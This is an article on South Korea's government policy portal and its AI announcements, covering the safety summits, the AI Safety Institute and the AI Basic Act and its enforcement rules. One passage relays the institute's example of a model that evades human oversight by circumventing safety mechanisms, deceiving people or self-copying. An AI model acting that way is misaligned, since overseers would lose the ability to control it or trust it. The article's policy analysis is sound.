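# Korea Policy Briefing (korea.kr) and its coverage of artificial intelligence

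## What the portal is and how it publishes AI policy

Korea Policy Briefing (대한민국 정책브리핑, korea.kr) is the South Korean government's official policy information website. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism runs it for the general public. It collects press releases from across the government, along with news articles, columns, speeches, videos and graphics about policy, which makes it one of the main public records of the government's announcements about artificial intelligence.

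The Ministry of Science and ICT leads the government's work on AI, including safety research. The AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, lets the science minister run Korea AISI, the state institute for AI safety (quoted in Korea AISI's slides, 2025). The stated purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from dangers connected with AI. The culture ministry mostly publicises what other ministries decide, though it has some AI projects of its own.

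The culture ministry's Policy Portal Division manages the site. The division is part of the Public Communication Office, which reports to the second vice minister. The ministry took its present form in February 2008, when it absorbed the Government Information Agency, the government's publicity body since 1999. Some of the portal's content dates from 2008, including *위대한 국민, 기적의 역사* ("A Great People, a History of Miracles"), a book for the republic's sixtieth anniversary.

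### Kinds of content

The Asia Business Daily's *Government Restores "Korea Policy Briefing"... Service Resumes from 3 p.m* lists three groups of material on the portal: policy news, including contributions and columns; digital content, such as videos and "card news" (short series of captioned images); and a "Briefing Room" of speeches and press releases.

The ministries write the press releases in the Briefing Room themselves. Policy news items look more like newspaper articles, with a headline, subheadings and quotations, but they draw on the same announcements and can end with the telephone numbers of the officials responsible. Columns are less closely tied to any one ministry. In sample code that the culture ministry gives to other ministries, press releases carry a code identifying the issuing ministry, but columns do not.

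Members of the public write some of the articles. The culture ministry has appointed "policy reporters" every year since 2008, and The Asia Business Daily's *MCST Holds Inaugural Ceremony for the "2026 Korea Policy Reporters Corps"* (2026) describes the latest group. The ministry chose 40 people from 831 applicants. Over about ten months, they visit places where a policy is in use, try it out and write about it for the portal and the government's blog. The ministry also trains them in "policy promotion planning" and gives awards to the best. Gong Hyeongsik, its head of public communication, hoped their work would "not stop at simply promoting policies", which suggests that promotion is at least part of the job.

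The ministry also makes videos from stories it selects from public submissions. 진 (2026), in *문체부, '1년의 변화 달라진 내 일상' 공모전 수상작 영상 공개*, reported on a contest for stories about how life had changed in the current government's first year. The ministry turned six winning entries, on subjects such as start-ups and childcare, into videos for the government's YouTube channel.

The culture ministry also judges how well other agencies publicise their policies. *4300여 명 국민 직접 투표…문체부, 2분기 정책 소통 혁신 우수사례 공개* (진, 2026) describes the second-quarter round, which covered 48 central agencies. Outside experts picked ten candidates, and 4,319 people voted online. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety won one of the two categories with short videos, made with generative AI, about drug rehabilitation and a counselling number. According to the culture ministry, the winning campaigns used AI and "answer engine optimisation",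 which means preparing material so that AI systems draw on it when answering questions. From 2026 the ministry holds these contests four times a year instead of twice.

### How a press release reaches the portal

The portal collects ministries' releases automatically, according to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's *외부 연계 기술서* (2025), a technical specification for outside feeds. Each ministry makes its releases available in XML, a text format that labels every part of a document. The portal requests the items from a given range of dates and reads the labelled fields, which include an identification number, the title and subtitles, the body text, any attachments, the time of first approval, the approver's name and the time an embargo ends. There is no field for an editor at the portal, and most of the specification's warnings concern broken images, stray formatting and dates, so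 any editing probably happens before a release leaves the ministry.

A ministry can also change the record later. A status code marks each item as new, updated or deleted, and a counter goes up by one with every revision. In the April 2025 version, the culture ministry told ministries that had not yet built the update and deletion functions to do so. Without them, the portal could keep showing wording that a ministry had already corrected or withdrawn on its own site. If a ministry changes a release's identification number, for example while moving its database, the portal registers the release twice, and the web portal Daum may show the old release as that day's news. Anyone who cites a release from the portal should therefore note the date they read it.

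The same version added a category called "사실은 이렇습니다", roughly "the facts are as follows", for replies to press reports. Ministries already published clarifications, explanations and rebuttals on their own websites, and some mixed them in with ordinary press releases. They now have to code replies to the media as "fact", while the specification's example codes a normal release as "brief". The category excludes explanatory material that does not answer a press report. An objection by the science ministry to a newspaper article about its AI policy would reach the portal through this category.

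### Official record and independent reporting

A ministry's rebuttal gives one side of a dispute, and the same caution applies to the rest of the portal. Its items are good evidence of what the government announced, when, and in what words, but much weaker evidence that a policy worked or that a forecast was sound, because the people responsible for the policy also decided what to publish about it. An independent reporter can talk to opponents, check the numbers and follow up after a deadline passes.

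In practice the two are harder to tell apart, since newspapers print a good deal of official material with little added. The Asia Business Daily's articles about the portal's restoration and the policy reporters take nearly every fact from the culture ministry and quote nobody critical of it. Choi (2024), in *New Culture Ministry office takes over promotion of Korea from abolished KOCIS*, at least noted that sceptics had doubted whether the abolished agency had the power or initiative to run global campaigns. Publication in a newspaper therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the government checked an article's contents.

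Governments also have reasons to prefer their own channels. *Yoon’s website expanded amid spat with reporters* describes how the office of President Yoon Suk-yeol expanded the press section of its website in late 2022, during a quarrel with the broadcaster MBC. The office had recently suspended the president's daily sessions with reporters, three days after an MBC journalist shouted a question at him. That website is separate from Korea Policy Briefing, but the episode shows why direct publication can appeal to officials when independent questioning matters most.

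### An example: the AI council of April 2024

The science ministry announced a high-level council on AI strategy on 4 April 2024. An English article about the council, *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’*, appears on South Korea's smart-city website, another government site, which credits Korea Policy Briefing as the source.

The article closely follows the ministry's account. It opens with the aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, and Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University, were to co-chair the council. Its other members included 23 private experts in fields such as semiconductors, research, law, and ethics and safety, and senior officials from several ministries. A separate advisory group of more than 100 companies would pass on suggestions about government investment and support. Lee called the ministry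 "the government department in charge of AI" and promised quick results.

Much of the article makes the economic case for AI. In joint research with the consulting firm Bain & Company, the ministry estimated that AI could be worth 310 trillion won to the economy as of 2026 if South Korea introduced it successfully in every industry. About 123 trillion won would come from extra sales and 185 trillion from lower costs. The ministry added that growth could rise by an average of 1.8 percentage points a year if the extra sales translated into GDP. Those are large conditions, and the article does not explain the method or include comment from an outside economist. The sectors it lists (services, manufacturing and information technology) account for only 237 trillion won, and it does not break down the rest.

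Safety gets less attention. The council was to advise on the safe use of AI, including ethics. One budget line in the spending plan covers both "safe AI-based infrastructure" and teaching people to use AI, so readers cannot tell how much the government meant to spend on safety.

The English version reads like an unedited machine translation. It calls the council the "Highest Threat Council" in one place and says in another that it has "a total of 7 people, including 32 head-level civil servants". In the budget, some lines swap the number of projects and the amount of money, and others give amounts that are ten times too large. Korean budgets often count in units of 100 million won (억), and the figures fit together exactly when read in that unit.

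| Spending area | English article | Reading that adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 755 billion won, 18 projects | 75.5 billion won, 18 projects |
| Workplaces | 2,881 billion won, 24 projects | 288.1 billion won, 24 projects |
| Public administration | 1,157 billion won, 14 projects | 115.7 billion won, 14 projects |
| AI skills and safe infrastructure | 13 billion won, 2,309 projects | 230.9 billion won, 13 projects |
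| Total | 69 billion won, 7,102 projects | 710.2 billion won, 69 projects |

A reader who relied on the English total would put the programme at less than a tenth of its real size.

The government has described what appears to be the same programme in a different tone for foreign readers. South Korea's national contact point added the *Implementation Plan for Nationwide Diffusion of AI into Everyday Life* (2025) to a policy database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entry begins with the race among large technology companies and the debate abroad over AI's risks, and includes the admission that "Korea is relatively late to the competition". The portal's article instead focuses on the country's strengths at every stage of the AI industry, from chips to networks.

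### AI policy in English

Official AI announcements are available in English in several places. Korea.net, which the government set up in 1999, introduces the country to foreigners in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The Korean Culture and Information Service, founded in 1971, ran it together with cultural centres abroad. Choi reported that the culture ministry abolished the agency in February 2024 and moved its duties to a new office under the first vice minister. Korea.net and Korea Policy Briefing therefore come from the same ministry, but separate offices run them for different audiences.

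The overseas work concerns the country's image as much as its policies. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Digital Transformation Era, Overseas Promotion Plan'*, the culture ministry planned to use AI to analyse how other countries see South Korea. It would also review information about the country in influential sources, such as the English Wikipedia and foreign governments' websites.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's own English releases are more useful for the detail of AI policy. One of them, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), reported on the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and appeared on a foreign ministry site for embassies six days after the meeting ended. It is still promotional, with a subheading that presents South Korea as "a powerhouse in AI and digital technology".

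### The fire of September 2025

On 26 September 2025 a fire at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon, took the portal offline. The culture ministry opened a temporary site on the morning of 29 September, with ministries' press releases on a simple bulletin board. Releases were probably the easiest material to restore, since each ministry prepares its own and sends them in a standard format.

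The full portal returned at 3 p.m. on 15 October, 19 days after the fire. The Asia Business Daily reported that service was close to its earlier level, but that videos, short-form videos and the ministries' briefing materials were still missing. The ministry, which had by then recovered 23 of 35 affected systems, promised to restore them promptly. By February 2026 it had assigned its new policy reporters to write for the portal.

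### Making policy documents readable by AI

On 30 June 2026 the government published its guide to policy changes for the second half of the year. Edaily's *AI교육 늘리고 연구비 자율성 확대…하반기 ICT 정책 변화* (2026) reported that the government would supply policy materials in a form that generative AI and search engines could read more easily.

A larger project was due to follow in December. Financial News' *Unleashing AI on Everything from Traditional Music to Tourism* (2026) described five datasets that four cultural institutions would release for AI training and services. For one of them, the National Library of Korea in Sejong is turning Korean and foreign policy documents into question-and-answer sets. The culture ministry will also provide connection details for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside data and tools, so that AI agents can consult the datasets directly.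 The ministry plans to add seven more datasets in 2027.

This project is separate from Korea Policy Briefing. Its policy documents come from the library, and the ministry will publish the data on another site, the Public Data Portal. An older service, the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's *문화체육관광부_e브리핑* (2022), is closer to Korea Policy Briefing's own work. It offers official announcements in two machine-readable formats, with titles, dates, subjects and keywords, and places no limits on reuse. However, it covers culture, sport and tourism, so it does not include the science ministry's AI announcements.

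## Announcements from the 2023 safety summit to the passage of the AI Basic Act

The AI council of April 2024 came between the international AI safety summits in Britain in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2024, South Korea also had a presidential committee on AI, a state AI safety institute and a general law on AI. The government mentioned safety at each step, but officials used the word for anything from deepfakes to AI systems that escape human control.

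### The Bletchley summit

Ministers from 28 countries met company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its report on the meeting, the Ministry of Science and ICT claimed three achievements, all of them diplomatic. Its delegation had learned how other governments planned to regulate AI, raised South Korea's standing as co-host of the next summit, and held talks with several governments and research bodies. The ministry referred once to risks that AI "may pose to humanity" but did not specify them.

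The delegation told other governments that South Korea wanted minimal regulation to avoid holding back the industry. It also asked them to support Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo. President Yoon Suk Yeol joined by video and presented the Digital Bill of Rights, a set of five principles (freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity) that the government had announced that September. He offered to help set up an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

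Britain and the United States announced AI safety research institutes at the summit. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, said only that his ministry would consider such institutes and a framework for safety testing. South Korea's one firm commitment was to help host the next meeting, which the ministry expected to be a "mini virtual summit" six months later.

### The Seoul summit

Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video meeting of leaders at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) promised that South Korea would launch its own AI Safety Institute as part of a global network. He wanted the summit to cover innovation and "inclusivity" (everyone sharing in AI's benefits) as well as safety. The only dangers he named were a widening digital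 divide and fake news made with deepfakes.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted two texts, the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety research. The annex, which appears in full as the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is the more specific about technical work. Its signatories intended to make their testing methods compatible and to coordinate their research. They listed steps that this "may include":

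- sharing information about what AI models can do, their limits and their risks
- monitoring harm and safety incidents
- creating tests and datasets together
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting research security

They also stated a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The text sets no deadlines or budgets, and it qualifies several steps with "where appropriate". It praises countries that create safety institutes but does not require any country to do so, so South Korea's promise of an institute comes from Yoon's speech. It also refers to testing "commercially and publicly available" systems, which excludes unreleased models.

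More governments joined on the second day. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. Companies made promises of their own. Some joined a pledge on the safety of the most advanced AI, and Asia Economy's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reported that 14 South Korean and foreign companies signed another on responsible research and development. (Asia Economy is the newspaper that also publishes as The Asia Business Daily.)

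At home, the presidential office presented the summit as an advance on Bletchley. Asia Economy's *President Yoon* quoted the office's claim that Seoul had produced the first agreement among heads of state and had made the summits the only gathering of leaders to discuss AI governance as a whole. Leaders had also taken part at Bletchley, ten by the science ministry's count, but Yoon regarded the agreement there as a ministerial one. The office treated the wider agenda as progress and did not mention that it could equally have meant less time for safety.

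According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee announced plans that week to open the promised institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. He said that the government could not ignore public anxiety about the risks of AI and, like Yoon, included deepfakes among his examples.

### The National AI Committee

Yoon launched the National AI Committee on 26 September 2024, at the Seoul hotel where the Go champion Lee Sedol had lost to the AI program AlphaGo eight years earlier. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) describes the committee as the central body for national AI policy. Yoon chaired it, and Yeom Jae-ho, who had co-chaired the April council, became vice chairman. The other members were 30 people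 from outside government, ten ministers or minister-level officials, the president's science secretary and a deputy director of the National Security Office.

The committee had five subcommittees, which covered technology; industry and the public sector; talent and infrastructure; law; and safety and trust. Oh Hye-yeon, a professor at the technical university KAIST, led the one on safety and trust. At the first meeting, Yeom presented the committee's mission, and Yoo Sang-im, the new science minister, outlined the national AI strategy. The head of the chipmaker SK Hynix spoke about private investment, and a vice minister explained how industry would adopt AI. Nobody gave a presentation on safety, but it came up in the discussion afterwards.

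Yoon's main message was that South Korea should become one of the world's top three AI powers. The science ministry had set the same goal for the April council without a date, but Asia Economy's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* quoted Yoon as saying that the country would reach it by 2027. The presidential office's English announcement omits the date, and neither account specifies a ranking or measure for judging success.

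Asia Economy's *Presidential Office* covered a briefing by Park Sang-wook, the president's science secretary. The government and private investors would build a 2 trillion won national computing centre by 2030 at the latest. It would raise computing capacity to more than 2 exaflops (2 billion billion calculations a second), 15 times the existing level. The office estimated that this was equal to 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies had said they were willing to invest 65 trillion won in AI between 2024 and 2027.

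The last of four "flagship projects" covered safety, security and global leadership. Park said the government would open the safety institute in November and pass the AI Basic Act within the year, and it met both deadlines. An official in the president's office expected the safety subcommittee to focus on deepfakes and fake news. Yoon also wanted to loosen copyright and privacy rules where they hindered innovation. The culture minister, who attended as a member, and the head of the privacy regulator promised a "very proactive approach" to these questions.

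### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The science ministry opened the Korea AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director. Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* reports that 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed at the opening to work with the institute on policy, testing and research. The institute also joined an international network of safety institutes from ten countries. The "shared ambition" of the Seoul summit had therefore become an organisation within about six months.

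The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists a research support section and three sections for the institute's main work. The policy section studies safety rules, works with institutes abroad and deals with AI risks to national security. The framework section classifies risks and tests models. The research section plans and carries out basic research. The institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists further tasks, such as collecting information on AI incidents, assessing how AI will affect jobs and the environment, and supporting the National AI Committee's safety subcommittee.

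At the launch, Kim said that the institute would assess and reduce the risks of using AI. He also promised to help South Korean companies with "risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness". These factors threaten companies' sales abroad but may not endanger the public. As part of its work, the institute advises companies on certification and foreign regulations, and Kim later compared himself to a Sherpa guiding them into foreign markets.

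The Korea AI Safety Institute's own description of dangerous AI is much starker. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples, taken from international discussions, of risks that a country might need to manage closely: a model that helps someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by getting round safety mechanisms, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The announcement of the institute's opening mentioned "loss of control", but only readers who knew the field would have connected those words with a model that deceives its operators.

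The Korea AI Safety Institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes a four-day workshop in January 2026 where about 30 of the institute's researchers met 11 American officials and scientists, some from national laboratories. They discussed how language models and AI agents could change chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and spent the most time on biology.

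The two roles can coexist, since a company may well want help finding dangerous behaviour in its own model. But they also create a conflict of interest, because the institute tests the products of companies it is supposed to help compete. Publishing the test results would let outsiders judge how it handles that conflict.

#### Whether the institute publishes its results

Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview with Kim, reported that the institute would test a range of AI services but would not disclose the results externally. Kim noted that institutions used different criteria and tools, and called for international standards. Those differences are a reasonable argument against ranking models by scores from different testers, but a weaker one for keeping a result secret, because a tester can publish the method along with the score.

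The policy has changed in at least one case. On 29 December 2025 the science ministry published the results of a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the South Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the ministry found the model scored higher on several safety tests than models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Favourable results for a domestic company are the easiest to publish, so this case is weak evidence of how the government would handle a bad result.

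By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models from South Korea and abroad, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry cited only one published evaluation, that of Kanana. It argued that South Korea was still unusually open, because Britain had published only two such evaluations, both with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and several others had published none. Kim's statement therefore still seems close to the truth as a general description of the institute's practice.

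All 42 evaluations took place after the models' release. Money Today found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before release, and the ministry did not answer when asked if it would create one. This limits what the institute can do about the dangers listed on its website, because a model that can help with weapons may already be in public use when testing starts.

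The institute publishes other work, including a regular forecast based on an analysis of news coverage. In *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), the Korea AI Safety Institute ranked AI safety institutes as the most prominent topic of May to July 2026, but warned that this partly reflected its own interests and choice of news.

Kim was still director in November 2026 and had shifted his emphasis towards the public. 김 (2026) interviewed him shortly before the institute's second anniversary in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Kim said that a state that had declared a transition to an AI society had to give citizens somewhere to discuss the worries this caused them. He wanted safety measures that ordinary people would notice, and warned that AI could harm even those who did not use it.

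### The release of 26 December 2024

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, as Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported. Earlier that month, Yoon had declared martial law and the Assembly had impeached him. Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, stressed in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both sides supported the law despite this turmoil. In its press release on the day of the vote, the science ministry named the president as chair of the National AI Committee and did not mention the impeachment.

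Smart City Korea, the government site that carried the article on the April council, has an English copy of the release. It is another machine translation and garbles most of the dates. *과학기술정보통신부, 단통법 폐지·AI기본법 제정 등 주요 법률 제개정 동향* (2024), a Korean summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, helps correct them.

| English copy | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| In force "in January 1" | In force in January 2026 |
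| "After the horror" | After promulgation (the Korean word 공포 can mean either) |
| "19Dog bill" | 19 bills (개 is a counting word and also means "dog") |
| Basic plan "3 Established annually" | A basic plan every three years |
| Follow-up rules in "'25. Top" | Follow-up rules in the first half of 2025 |
| Committee launched "in September last year" | Committee launched in September 2024 |

The English copy also refers to a "one-year grace period", meaning the year between the law's promulgation and its entry into force, not the later grace period on fines.

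The ministry said that the Assembly had merged 19 bills after more than four years of discussion. That discussion began in July 2020, when members first proposed an AI law, but all 19 bills came from the Assembly elected in 2024. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists 12 bills from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from members of both. In its release, the ministry mentioned the agreement between the parties but not the opposition's larger share.

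The ministry summarised the law under three headings: governance, support for industry and trust, in that order. The order by itself is weak evidence of the government's priorities, because it follows the order of the law itself. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation (2026), the committee and the safety institute come in Articles 7 and 12, before the chapter on technology and industry, and the articles on ethics and trust come after both.

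The ministry gave more detail about support for industry than about companies' duties. It cited ten articles that support industry, in areas such as research, data, data centres and start-ups. Of the five it cited under trust, two let the government support voluntary certification and impact assessments, and only three impose duties on companies. The ministry named these duties without explaining them, and left out the fines and its own power to investigate.

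The ministry's release did not mention a category of systems that matters especially for advanced AI. It presented all three duties as rules for "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives or rights, and for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Shin & Kim's analysis shows that the safety duty in Article 32 applies to a separate group, AI systems above a certain scale. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report to the science minister. This duty is probably the part of the law closest to the safety institute's concerns about dangerous models.

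The ministry also called the law the world's second general law on AI. Choi and Shin & Kim agree that it is second, after the EU's. Shin & Kim note that, unlike the EU's law, South Korea's does not ban any particular uses of AI.

Yoo, the science minister, said the law would reduce uncertainty for companies, encourage large investments and help the country become one of the top three AI powers. He added that it was "not the end but the beginning". Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* follows the release closely and quotes only Yoo, who promised to move quickly on detailed rules, support for industry and the national computing centre.

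Those detailed rules also had to settle disagreements that the ministry did not mention that day. Nine days earlier, members of the Assembly's judiciary committee had disagreed about the law's scope and the use of copyrighted material as AI data, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The clause on the ministry's power to investigate also drew objections. The ministry replied that follow-up legislation could deal with the disagreements.

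Later academic criticism is consistent with the balance of the release. 양 (2025) described the law as a mix of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. 양 also found nothing in the law about AI in social security and wanted the detailed rules to cover it.

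## Explaining the AI Basic Act as it took effect, 2025 to January 2026

The AI Basic Act left many definitions, thresholds and procedures to an enforcement decree, which the president issues. The Ministry of Science and ICT spent much of 2025 drafting the decree. Throughout, the ministry presented the Act as a law to promote industry with as little regulation as possible. The low fines and the narrow scope of the strictest duties fit that description, but the ministry, rather than the Act, did some of the narrowing.

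### From outline to entry into force

The ministry meant to publish a draft by the end of June 2025 but missed that date, as Lee noted in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American research institute. On 8 September it presented an outline to the new National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the ministry had used a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and gathered opinions in 74 meetings. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations". The article does not break down who the experts were, so readers cannot tell from these figures whose views prevailed.

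In October, Hwang Jeonga of the Democratic Party pressed the ministry in the National Assembly to be more lenient with companies, arguing that the Act's investigations and fines could hold back the industry. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and said the ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Business Daily reported.

The ministry opened the draft decree for comment from 12 November to 22 December. Its press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promised a grace period of at least one year on fines and funding to help companies pay for testing, certification and impact assessments. Bae called the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for the government's goal of making Korea one of the top three AI powers.

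The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December, before it took effect. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*, public bodies must give priority consideration to AI-based products when they buy goods and services. The amendments also provide grounds for exempting those bodies from liability for damage these products cause. Other changes support start-ups, research institutes and people who have difficulty using or affording AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of contents shows three added articles, all in the chapter on technology and industry. Some changes applied from 22 January 2026, but Shin & Kim noted that those needing further rules would not apply until 21 July.

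The president signed the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The Act came into force the next day, so companies that had seen drafts for months had the final text for only a day beforehand.

### The duties

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators". These are companies that develop AI and provide it to others, and companies that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. Foreign companies count if they affect the South Korean market or users there. The Act does not cover AI that serves only national defence or security.

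#### Notice and labelling

Article 31 imposes three duties on companies. A company that offers a product based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. It must label what its generative AI produces. If the result is a sound, image or video that people could easily mistake for reality, the company must make clear to users that AI generated it. The draft decree exempted AI that a company uses only internally and cases where the use of AI is obvious.

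#### High-impact AI

AI counts as high-impact only if it serves a listed field, however serious its possible effects on people. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten fields:

- energy
- drinking water
- health services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
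- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgments about individuals, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils

An eleventh entry lets a presidential decree add more, so the list can grow without a new vote in the Assembly.

Under Article 33, a company must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to decide. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, extendable once by another 30. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from an American technology think tank, noted that neither the Act nor the draft specified whether companies must check again after, for example, a major update.

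Article 34 then requires the company to manage risks, explain the AI's results where feasible, protect users, have people supervise the AI and document all of this. Under the draft decree, the company must keep the records for five years and publish the main points on its website, apart from trade secrets. To avoid duplication, the ministry accepts compliance with similar rules in other laws, such as the law on digital medical products. Article 35 only requires companies to make an effort to assess the AI's effect on basic rights.

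The ministry also decided that AI is not high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision, according to the news site Digital Today. The Act's definition contains no such condition. Hiring is a listed field, but a program that ranks job applicants could fall outside the category if a manager makes the final choice, even if the manager nearly always follows the ranking. Article 34 lists human supervision as one of several safeguards, but the ministry's reading makes human involvement a reason to drop the others.

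#### High-performance AI

Article 32 imposes safety duties on very large AI systems. Under the decree, a system must meet all of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform
- it uses the most advanced technology
- it could affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously

The threshold is a cumulative total of operations. An English translation of the ministry's November release and the Stimson paper both describe it as operations "per second", but that would measure a computer's speed. A computing centre of 2 exaflops, the size the government planned in 2024, would need about 19 months at full speed to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

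Companies that meet the conditions must document how they manage risks and send the results to the ministry. A model that passes the computing threshold must also meet the other two conditions before this duty applies. The ministry said the duty was meant for cases where highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable, a danger its 2024 announcements had barely mentioned. In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

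### An example: an image generator

A South Korean start-up that offers the public an image generator built on another company's model would be an AI business operator because it provides a service. The rules on high-impact AI would not apply, since image generation is not a listed field. Nor would the safety duties for very large systems, which the ministry places on their developers. The start-up would still have notice and labelling duties, which Shin & Kim explain using the ministry's transparency guideline.

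The start-up can give advance notice in its terms of service or on the screen. The labels depend on the picture and where it goes.

| Situation | What the start-up must do |
|---|---|
| The picture stays within the service | Show a logo or message on the screen, or label the picture |
| A customer downloads a cartoon | Put a visible label on the picture, or use an invisible watermark or metadata and tell the customer at least once |
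| A customer downloads a realistic fake photograph | Use a label that people can recognise without a machine |
| The fake photograph is part of an artistic work | Use a label that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work |

The guideline is stricter on realistic fakes than the decree, which also allows labels that users can easily check with software. The start-up must also consider its main users' age and physical and social circumstances.

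Its customers have no labelling duty. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, who counts as a user. If a customer crops out the logo and posts the picture as news, the Act has no direct way to punish them. A bill before the Assembly in February 2026 would require people who post such material to label it. Other laws cover some kinds of misuse. Lee notes that making sexually explicit deepfakes with intent to distribute them can bring five years in prison.

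A foreign company would have the same labelling duties. It would also need a representative in South Korea if it met any of four conditions in the draft decree: annual sales of 1 trillion won, sales of 10 billion won from AI services, an average of a million daily users in the country, or an official demand after an incident involving its AI.

### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to ITIF, Article 43 applies it to three failures: not telling users about the AI, not appointing a required representative, and not obeying an order to correct a violation. A missing label on a picture is not on that list, so the ministry would have to order the start-up to fix the problem before it could impose a fine. Article 42 allows up to three years in prison, but only for people who leak confidential business information they learn through their duties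 under the Act.

Companies' duties under the Act began on 22 January 2026. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will not impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or serious damage to the country. A start-up that never labelled its AI-generated pictures in 2026 would therefore break the law but face little risk.

Article 40 of the Act itself lets the ministry investigate any suspected violation. The draft decree let it decline if it already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for improper reasons, but neither ground limits investigations to disasters. That limit is the ministry's own policy, which it could probably drop without the Assembly's approval.

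### "Minimum regulation"

Park (2026) found in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry spoke of "balancing facilitation and regulation" before the law passed and called its approach "pro-innovation" afterwards. In a press release of 22 January 2026, which Park cites from Korea Policy Briefing, the ministry said that the Act focused on promoting industry and followed the principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Kim Kyung-man, the official in charge of AI policy, said that the Act "is not regulation, but a perspective of setting a benchmark".

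The first description is defensible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* points out that the Act does not regulate the providers of most AI systems. The largest possible fine under the EU's law, €35 million, is roughly 2,000 times South Korea's. Kim's version is harder to accept, since the Act sets legal duties and lets the ministry enforce them.

Lee reports that lawmakers describe 80 to 90 percent of the Act as promotion. The amended Act has 46 articles. Six (13 percent) set out companies' duties, and 17 (37 percent) are in the chapter on technology and industry. The rest deal with matters such as definitions, committees, ethics and penalties. The lawmakers are right that little of the text is regulation, but they count nearly everything else as promotion. Article counts are also a crude measure, because the single article on labelling affects every company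 that offers generative AI.

What counts as "minimum" regulation also depends on what the regulation is for. Article 1 lists protecting human rights and dignity among the law's purposes, alongside quality of life and national competitiveness. The ministry mostly explained the phrase in terms of the burden on companies, but a rule that burdens companies lightly can still be too weak to protect people.

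### First or second in the world

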